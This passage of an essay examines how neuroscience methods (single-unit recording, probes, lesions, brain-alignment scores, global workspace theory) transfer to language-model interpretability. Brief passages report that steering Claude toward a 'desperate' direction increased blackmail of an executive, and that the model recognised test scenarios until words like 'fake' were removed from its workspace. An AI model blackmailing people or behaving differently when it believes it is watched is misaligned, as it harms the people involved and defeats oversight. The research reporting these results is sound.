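Recording from one unit makes sense if the unit is more than an arbitrary direction in the space of activations. In a feed-forward layer there is reason to think so, because the function f acts on each unit separately, which makes the layer's output depend on which directions the units represent. For example, if two units have sums of 1 and −1, and f replaces negative values with zero, the result is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees before applying f changes the sums to (1.41, 0), which f leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead.

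Activation functions that act on each unit separately encourage a network to align features with units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compares this to a processor whose operations act on bytes, which encourages programmers to store related information in one byte instead of scattering it across memory. He calls the axes defined by these units a privileged basis. Many units still respond to several unrelated things, he adds, so a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with units.

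The residual stream doesn't have even this encouragement. Blocks read from it and write to it through tables of weights. If R rotates the stream h, and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation, then

Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh)

so an engineer can rotate the stream, adjust every table to match, and get the same model, apart from complications in a normalisation step. In theory, a single entry of the stream should be no more informative than a random direction.

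In practice, some entries do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting weights during training. According to Anthropic's summary, they confidently ruled out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Adam and plain gradient descent set the size of each weight change differently. Suppose the slopes of the error for two weights are 3 and 1, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent changes the weights by 0.3 and 0.1. Adam divides each slope by a running measure of that weight's recent slopes, so its first step changes both weights by about 0.1. If the engineer first rotates the coordinates so that the slopes become 3.16 and 0, Adam changes only the first coordinate. In the original coordinates, this changes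 the weights by about 0.095 and 0.032, which is a different direction from Adam's step without the rotation. The rotation doesn't affect the direction of gradient descent's step.

*Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a forum post, explains that if a network is rotated, trained and then rotated back, gradient descent gives the same model it would have given without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) found that two rotationally equivalent transformers diverged from the first step when trained with Adam. A newer algorithm called Muon is unaffected by the choice of axes, according to Singh's mathematical test. Researchers could check whether models trained with Muon have fewer special entries, as they should if Adam is the main cause.

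A physiologist records from a physical cell, but a researcher who finds a striking tuning curve in one dimension of the residual stream has to consider that the dimension may be an accident of the coordinate system. Even so, the outlier dimensions are more than noise. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work by Kovaleva and others in which removing them significantly worsened performance. Single-unit recording is less justified in the residual stream than in a feed-forward layer, but it may still find something the model depends on.

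Outliers can also distort population methods. If two inputs differ by 10 in one outlier entry and by 0.1 in each of the other 4,095, the outlier accounts for about 71% of the squared distance between them. The *Primer* also reports that the size of the outliers in a token's representation correlates highly with how often the token appeared in training. A similarity analysis could therefore group words by how common they are, and a researcher might mistake the groups for categories of meaning. Repeating the analysis without the outlier entries would reveal the error.

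### Spikes, speed and memory

An activation can be treated as a firing rate as long as it can't be negative. Activations in the residual stream often are negative, which makes measures designed for firing rates unreliable there. The selectivity index from the study by Morcos and colleagues, the difference between two average responses divided by their sum, should lie between 0 and 1. With averages of 3 and −2 it is 5, and with 1 and −1 it requires division by zero. A program that ranks every unit by this index will include values like 5 even though they are invalid.

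Other methods depend on timing. Psychologists use reaction times to find out which decisions are hard, because people take longer over them. A standard transformer passes easy and hard tokens through the same number of layers, so its running time depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on harder problems, so token counts are a closer substitute for reaction times. But training can also make a model wordy for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

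Feedback affects the interpretation of lesions. In a brain, silencing area A disturbs area B, which may send a disturbed signal back to A within milliseconds. Within one pass of a transformer, an ablation affects only later layers. But each token the model generates becomes part of its input. If the ablation changes the third word of a reply, both the ablation and the changed word affect every later word. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing the intact and ablated models on identical text, one token at a time, but not by measuring only the finished reply.

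The difference in memory is more surprising. Neuroscientists often look for short-term memory in neurons that keep firing after a stimulus has gone. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a direction that would show a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue. On new dialogues, it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind, compared with about 7% for guessing.

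This result would have been convincing in many decoding studies. But when the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content and activated it only weakly. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

Sofroniew and colleagues found better evidence for a different kind of memory. In texts about two people with different emotions, a later reference to one of them, such as "her", reactivated the direction for that person's emotion in the later layers. A transformer's attention heads can retrieve what the model computed for earlier tokens, so the information doesn't have to stay active in between. A neuroscientist who recorded the model's activity only at the words between the two mentions could wrongly conclude that it no longer had information about her emotion. The researchers conclude that a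 lasting emotional state, if there is one, is either in a form that a linear probe can't detect or implicit in what attention can retrieve.

### Different ways of learning

Evolution and development shape a brain before it learns anything, and its synapses then change partly in response to nearby activity and chemicals. Training a network uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects one overall error, then adjusts all the weights. How far brains do anything like this is still disputed, according to He and colleagues. They suggest that if learning in brains is more local, it may produce more separate modules, making it easier to match functions to places. A researcher who expects equally separate modules in a language model may mistake the absence of a clean lesion effect for a failed experiment, when it is a correct observation of a less modular system.

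Barrett and colleagues point out an advantage of studying networks rather than brains. Researchers can in principle know every stimulus a network has ever received and the exact procedure that set its weights, which no biologist knows about an animal. But this holds only if the developer publishes the data.

Training data matter because psychological tests often rely on being new to the subject. A child who is asked where a character will look for a hidden toy has probably not read the scientific literature on false beliefs, but a language model may well have been trained on it. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* makes a similar point about a classic coin-toss puzzle, whose answer a model could learn from many written sources. A psychologist may then mistake memory for reasoning when the model answers correctly. A simple way to tell the two apart is to change the story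 so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### How text produces human-like labels

A model can acquire a human-looking arrangement of emotions by counting words. Suppose a small collection of texts contains these numbers of sentences in which an emotion word appears together with "funeral" or "wedding":

| | Funeral | Wedding |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | 8 | 1 |
| Sorrow | 7 | 1 |
| Joy | 1 | 8 |

If we treat each row as a direction in a plane, the cosine of the angle between two rows, a standard measure of similarity, is almost exactly 1 for grief and sorrow but only about 0.25 for grief and joy. Similar emotions have similar counts because the people who wrote the sentences wrote about them in similar ways, so this pattern can appear without anything in the table feeling grief.

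A language model learns much more than word counts. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that predicting what a person in a text will say or do often requires representing how the person feels, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. When they applied PCA to the model's directions for 171 emotions, the main axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and another ran from calm to intense ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in another study, positions on these axes correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66, respectively.

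Such a match is weak evidence that a language model has anything like a human emotional system, because the model could have learned the arrangement from human writing. The same match in a monkey's brain would be remarkable, because the monkey could not have learned it that way. Sofroniew and colleagues call the match unsurprising and expect that a much simpler model of word meanings would show something similar. They also say that their method could find directions for hunger or physical soreness, which few people would take as evidence that the model was hungry or sore.

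Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes language models that could predict activity in the auditory cortex even though they had never received sound. The models were tracking word length, and longer written words tend to have more sounds. When Toneva's group removed the information about word length, the models could no longer predict that activity. She adds that the group caught this misleading result only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood.

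### Is a "desperate" direction desperation?

Steering Claude along the "desperate" direction made it blackmail an executive more often, so the direction affects behaviour as well as labelling text. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), who are psychologists of emotion, argue that this effect is not enough to justify the term "functional emotions". They also look for an interpretation of the situation that depends on context, and a reorganisation of processing in response. When a person is frightened, for example, attention narrows, decisions speed up, the body prepares to act, and these changes last for the whole episode.

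Goldenberg and Gross grant that Claude partly meets the first requirement. But they object to treating one consistent direction per emotion as evidence of an emotion, because brain imaging has not found one consistent pattern per emotion in people. A meta-analysis of hundreds of imaging studies found that categories such as fear did not match specific brain regions. Goldenberg and Gross think the directions are better described as representations of what emotion words mean.

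Their conclusion seems right, but the argument from consistency is weaker than it looks. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations over 1,200 stories for each emotion. Averaging produces one direction per emotion however much the stories differ, so it can't show whether the model's response to fear is uniform. To compare that response with the human findings, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary between frightening situations.

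Goldenberg and Gross write that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, with no narrowing of attention and no faster route for urgent information. The order of the layers is fixed, but how much an attention head takes from each earlier token depends on the current activations, so an emotion direction could in principle reorganise processing by making a model concentrate on a threat in its text. Comparing the heads' attention weights with and without steering would test this. Testing for faster responses would require a substitute for speed, such as the number of tokens the model writes before it acts.

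Goldenberg and Gross do not require a biological body for an emotion. In their example, a crowd faces a common threat, and attention narrows and decisions speed up across many people without any single body having the emotion. This is a careful way to transfer a concept from psychology because it states what the emotion does and leaves open what it is made of. Researchers can then test whether a language model shows those effects.

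### When is a borrowed method safe?

Few of these differences stop a method from running, and some methods need very little from the system they analyse. Canonical correlation analysis requires only two sets of recorded activity, and Barrett and colleagues list it among the methods that can move between networks and brains without modification. A probe needs labelled inputs and a list of numbers for each. Neither method requires spikes, evolution or a particular arrangement of cells, so a researcher can run both on a transformer, and the differences can mislead her only when she interprets the results.

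Researchers can check a finding by changing how the network is written down without changing what it does. They can reorder the units in a layer along with their weights, or rotate the residual stream and adjust the weight matrices that read from and write to it. A finding about the computation should stay the same. Similarity analysis with Euclidean distances gives the same result after either change. Averages over neighbouring units change with reordering, so they shouldn't be used to explain a standard layer. The selection of language units doesn't change with reordering but does with rotation, because it ranked single entries of the residual stream. This doesn't refute the study, since training may have made those entries special, but the study needs another control. The researchers could remove the same number of random directions from the stream, as Zhou and colleagues did in an image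 network, and see whether language performance drops less than when the selected units are removed.

A probe that reads information the network doesn't use can also pass this check, so the researcher has to identify any other facts her conclusion relies on and test them in the network. To claim that steering towards "desperate" increases blackmail in a given scenario, she needs a steering experiment and a comparison with other directions. Sofroniew and colleagues did both. To claim that the model was in a desperate state, she would also need evidence that the state lasts and changes how the model processes what it reads. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting state and did not find one.

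## Do networks become more like brains as they grow?

The argument from size requires only that networks and brains share a problem, even if they work differently. A stronger version is that networks become more like brains as they grow, so methods made for brains should suit the largest networks best. Researchers can test this version because they have a standard way to score how closely a network resembles a brain.

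### Scoring a network against a brain

To measure brain alignment, researchers give a person and a network the same input, such as a recorded story and its transcript. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts the signal in each voxel. They fit the weights on some stories, predict the responses to others, and correlate the predictions with the recordings. No model can reach a correlation of 1, because a voxel's signal varies even when the person hears the same story again. If the person hears the test story N times and the researchers average the recordings, the highest possible correlation, or noise ceiling, is

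r_max = 1 ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ (N × signal))

where "signal" is the variance that the story causes and "noise" is the rest. If the noise is ten times the signal, the ceiling is 0.30 for one hearing and 0.71 for ten. A model that correlates at 0.6 with the ten-hearing average therefore reaches about 85% of what is possible.

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used this method to compare language models of different sizes. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, which gave roughly 33,000 readings per voxel. Six models from the OPT family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Prediction improved by about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, and the researchers put the typical gain at 4.4% for every tenfold increase in size. Above about 30 billion, the scores levelled off.

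The levelling off may have little to do with brains. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the researchers entered every activation at four delays. The number of weights to fit was therefore four times the width of the residual stream, and grew with it.

| OPT model | Width | Weights per voxel | Readings per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 | 33,000 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 8,192 | 33,000 |
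| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 | 33,000 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 | 33,000 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 | 33,000 |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 | 33,000 |

The plateau begins where the weights start to outnumber the brain readings. Antonello and colleagues suspect that this causes the plateau, and that the larger models would do better with more brain data. They also found that ten times as many training stories improved prediction by 122%, far more than a larger model did. Networks trained on sound improved by about 32% for each tenfold increase in size, but the smallest of them had only 8 million parameters and a low score to improve on.

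There is therefore good evidence that networks become slightly more like brains as they grow, up to 30 billion parameters. It is unknown whether this continues in larger models such as Mistral Large 4, which is six times as large as the largest model in the study.

### What a good score can hide

A network can predict brain responses to new stimuli even if most of its representations are unlike the brain's, so Antonello and colleagues go too far when they write that such a network must use similar ones. The test measures only how well the network's activity predicts the brain's, and not the reverse. Suppose a voxel's signal depends only on how long and how surprising each word is. One network has two units, which encode these two properties. Another has 1,000 units, two of which encode them while the other 998 do something else. With enough data, both networks predict the signal perfectly,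 although nearly everything in the second is unrelated to it. Larger networks provide more units to predict from, so their scores can rise even as they add activity that has no counterpart in the brain.

The information that produces a good prediction may also have nothing to do with language. Antonello and colleagues found one such case in their own data. The signal in some voxels drifts during the first minute of a scan. A network that has received only 64 tokens carries information about how recently the story began, and the regression can use this to predict the drift. The error inflated scores by up to 20%, mostly in areas that process the sounds of speech, so the researchers discarded the first 100 seconds of every test story. Toneva's group found that word length could produce a similarly misleading match. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) argues more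 generally against relying too heavily on brain scores.

Confounds don't explain everything, because larger models still tended to predict brain activity better when Antonello and colleagues used as little as an hour of brain data. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) concludes more cautiously from such results that language models and the brain's language network correspond to some extent but not one to one. For instance, a language model also learns to predict line breaks, which isn't part of a person's knowledge of language.

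The match between a network and the brain can be real but limited to part of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who lesioned the language units of ten models, argue in a second paper from 2025, *From Language to Cognition*, that language models outgrow the human language network. If so, we should not expect alignment with that network to rise indefinitely, because larger models may be acquiring abilities that depend on other parts of the human brain. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) extends the comparison beyond the language network, to tasks where people have to come up with ideas.

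### Better vision, worse models of vision?

The best early support for the idea that networks become more like brains as they grow came from image networks. Networks trained only to classify photographs turned out to be the most accurate models of the ventral stream, the visual pathway that supports object recognition, although nobody had fitted them to brain data. This made it reasonable to expect that networks that classified better would also predict brain activity better.

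*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) claims that networks optimized for performance are becoming worse models of a late stage of the ventral visual pathway. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) makes the point more broadly. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) describes the effect of scale on brain alignment as unclear and sets out to relate alignment to network size and training set size.

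Engineers can enlarge a network while keeping its design, or improve its accuracy with new designs and training data. Alignment with brains could rise with the first change and fall with the second, for example if the new training rewards cues that primates don't use. In practice developers combine both changes, so the stronger version of the argument holds only if alignment rises under that combination.

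### Do large networks converge?

Networks might also come to resemble one another. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large models converge on a shared representation. If so, findings about one model would carry over to others, which would help interpretability whether or not the models resemble brains. The evidence so far depends on what researchers compare. Few of the units in Gurnee's comparison had counterparts in other models, but Lan and colleagues found similar feature spaces across models.

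Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like brains. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so similarities between them could come from the shared data. A better test would compare systems with different experience, such as a network and an animal. High-low frequency detectors could provide such a test. These units respond where fine detail on one side of a boundary meets coarse detail on the other. Interpretability researchers first described them in image networks, and neuroscientists then looked for them in the visual cortex of mice. A match would suggest that such detectors are useful for vision in general, but not that networks become more like brains as they grow, because the units belong to the early stages of visual processing in networks that are tiny by current standards.

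### The global workspace

The most ambitious comparison so far concerns how a system organises information, rather than how well its activations predict brain scans. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an account of why people can report and reason with only some of what their brains process. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and reaches all of the processors. The workspace can hold only a little at once, so contents compete for entry. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long fibres. It predicts "ignition", a sudden jump in activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus that people become aware of.

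Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since people can usually report what they are conscious of, the researchers began by searching for directions in the residual stream that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. They calculated how a tiny change in the stream h at layer ℓ and token t would alter the final layer at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

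J = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

The researchers combine J with the table that turns the final layer into word scores, which gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

Averaging across texts is the important step because it distinguishes directions that generally make the model more likely to mention spiders from those that do so only in one setting. For example, a direction that raises the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts has an average effect of 2. A direction that raises it by 6 in the first text but lowers it by 3 in the other two has an average effect of 0.

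The "J-space" consists of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, so principal component analysis, or any other method that ranks patterns by variance, would give it little weight.

### What the J-space does

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these directions do more than prepare words for output. One prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared among the top readings in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet.

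The researchers also tested whether the effect depended on the J-space or whether any representation of the same concept would produce it. They built a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

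The theory also predicts that many processes should be able to use the same item in the workspace. The researchers tested this by swapping one country, month, animal or number for another, using the same swap for every question. This gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This is fairly good evidence for a shared format, but many failures remain unexplained.

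The most distinctive tests found a difference between flexible and routine tasks. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a similar test, the model ended lines of text at the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer.

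When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, Sonnet could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions. It became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, writing sonnets and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's summary lists simple factual recall among the abilities that survive, but Sonnet's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, also fell below Haiku's.

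Results like this make it hard to distinguish flexible tasks from automatic ones. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as not depending on it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. The language and line-width tests avoid this problem because the researchers could say beforehand which tasks should change.

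### Signs of a workspace in the structure

The J-space behaved like a workspace only in the middle of the model, from about 38% to 92% of its depth. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and readings from later layers just gave the next word. In the middle range, feed-forward layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and certain attention heads copied the J-space directions from token to token.

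To look for ignition, the researchers blended the input for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the network's depth onwards, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace but only some of its architecture. They did not find separate specialised processors, and a transformer has no feedback within a single pass. They are unsure whether the abrupt switch corresponds to ignition in the brain, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

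How the J-space changes with a model's size is also unclear. Swapping the same hidden steps worked in 54% of trials in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and the larger Opus 4.5, which weakly suggests an increase followed by a plateau. Three models are too few to establish a trend, particularly since the lens might fit some models better than others.

### What outside experts made of it

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects three separate responses invited by Anthropic. Dehaene and Naccache, whose own theory was at stake, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the model and the brain. The brain's workspace probably depends on dedicated cells, whereas the model's J-space shares its units with everything else. A language model also lacks a body and lasting memories of events.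 Twenty-five active directions seemed too many to them, since people hold three or four items in mind. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found about six present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, think the study provides strong evidence for a set of privileged representations but leaves open whether they form a unified workspace. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction, for example, might influence the model through separate mechanisms and have little to do with one another. Their broad influence doesn't settle the question, because the lens selects directions for their effect on future words and could be expected to pick out influential ones. Butlin and his co-authors regard the study as evidence of access consciousness, the availability of information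 for reasoning and report, but remain highly uncertain about subjective experience.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The replication matters because outsiders can't inspect Claude. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but is not convinced of all the details and offers no strong opinion on the comparison with brains.

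### Did the brain theory predict anything new?

Nanda argues that one could have expected a working memory without neuroscience. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to represent 7 somewhere, and if many circuits use that result, storing it in a consistent format is efficient. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier evidence. Li and others had read out hidden intermediate steps with an older lens and changed answers by altering those steps, and Janiak and others had found sharp boundaries in middle layers when they blended inputs.

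The theory contributed more to the choice of experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed tests that psychologists use to separate conscious from unconscious processing, including one in which a person has to avoid an obvious response. In the version for Claude, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected how well the model named France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. Somebody studying factual recall would have had little reason to ask for a different country, and without that task the direction would have looked unimportant in those layers.

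The idea that a model reasons with what it is disposed to say also led to a new training method. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the related J-space directions undid part of the improvement. Researchers predicted this improvement from the theory's link between report and reasoning, although an engineer could have predicted it from the working-memory account.

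The lens has also helped with a problem from the blackmail experiments, where the final version of Sonnet 4.5 too often recognised that it was in a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the scenario. When researchers removed the directions for those words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none, and said that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%.

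### Resemblance and method are separate matters

Claude doesn't have to resemble a brain for any of these uses of the lens to work. The calculation only requires a network whose output responds to small changes in its activations. Even if neuroscientists abandoned global workspace theory, replacing "spider" with "ant" would still change the answer from 8 to 6. A method or experimental design from neuroscience can therefore work on a network that doesn't resemble a brain.

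Resemblance to a brain doesn't make a neuroscience method valid for a network either. For example, averages over neighbouring units depend on the arbitrary order of the units in a layer. They would be no more meaningful in a language model that predicted the activity of every brain voxel up to the noise ceiling.
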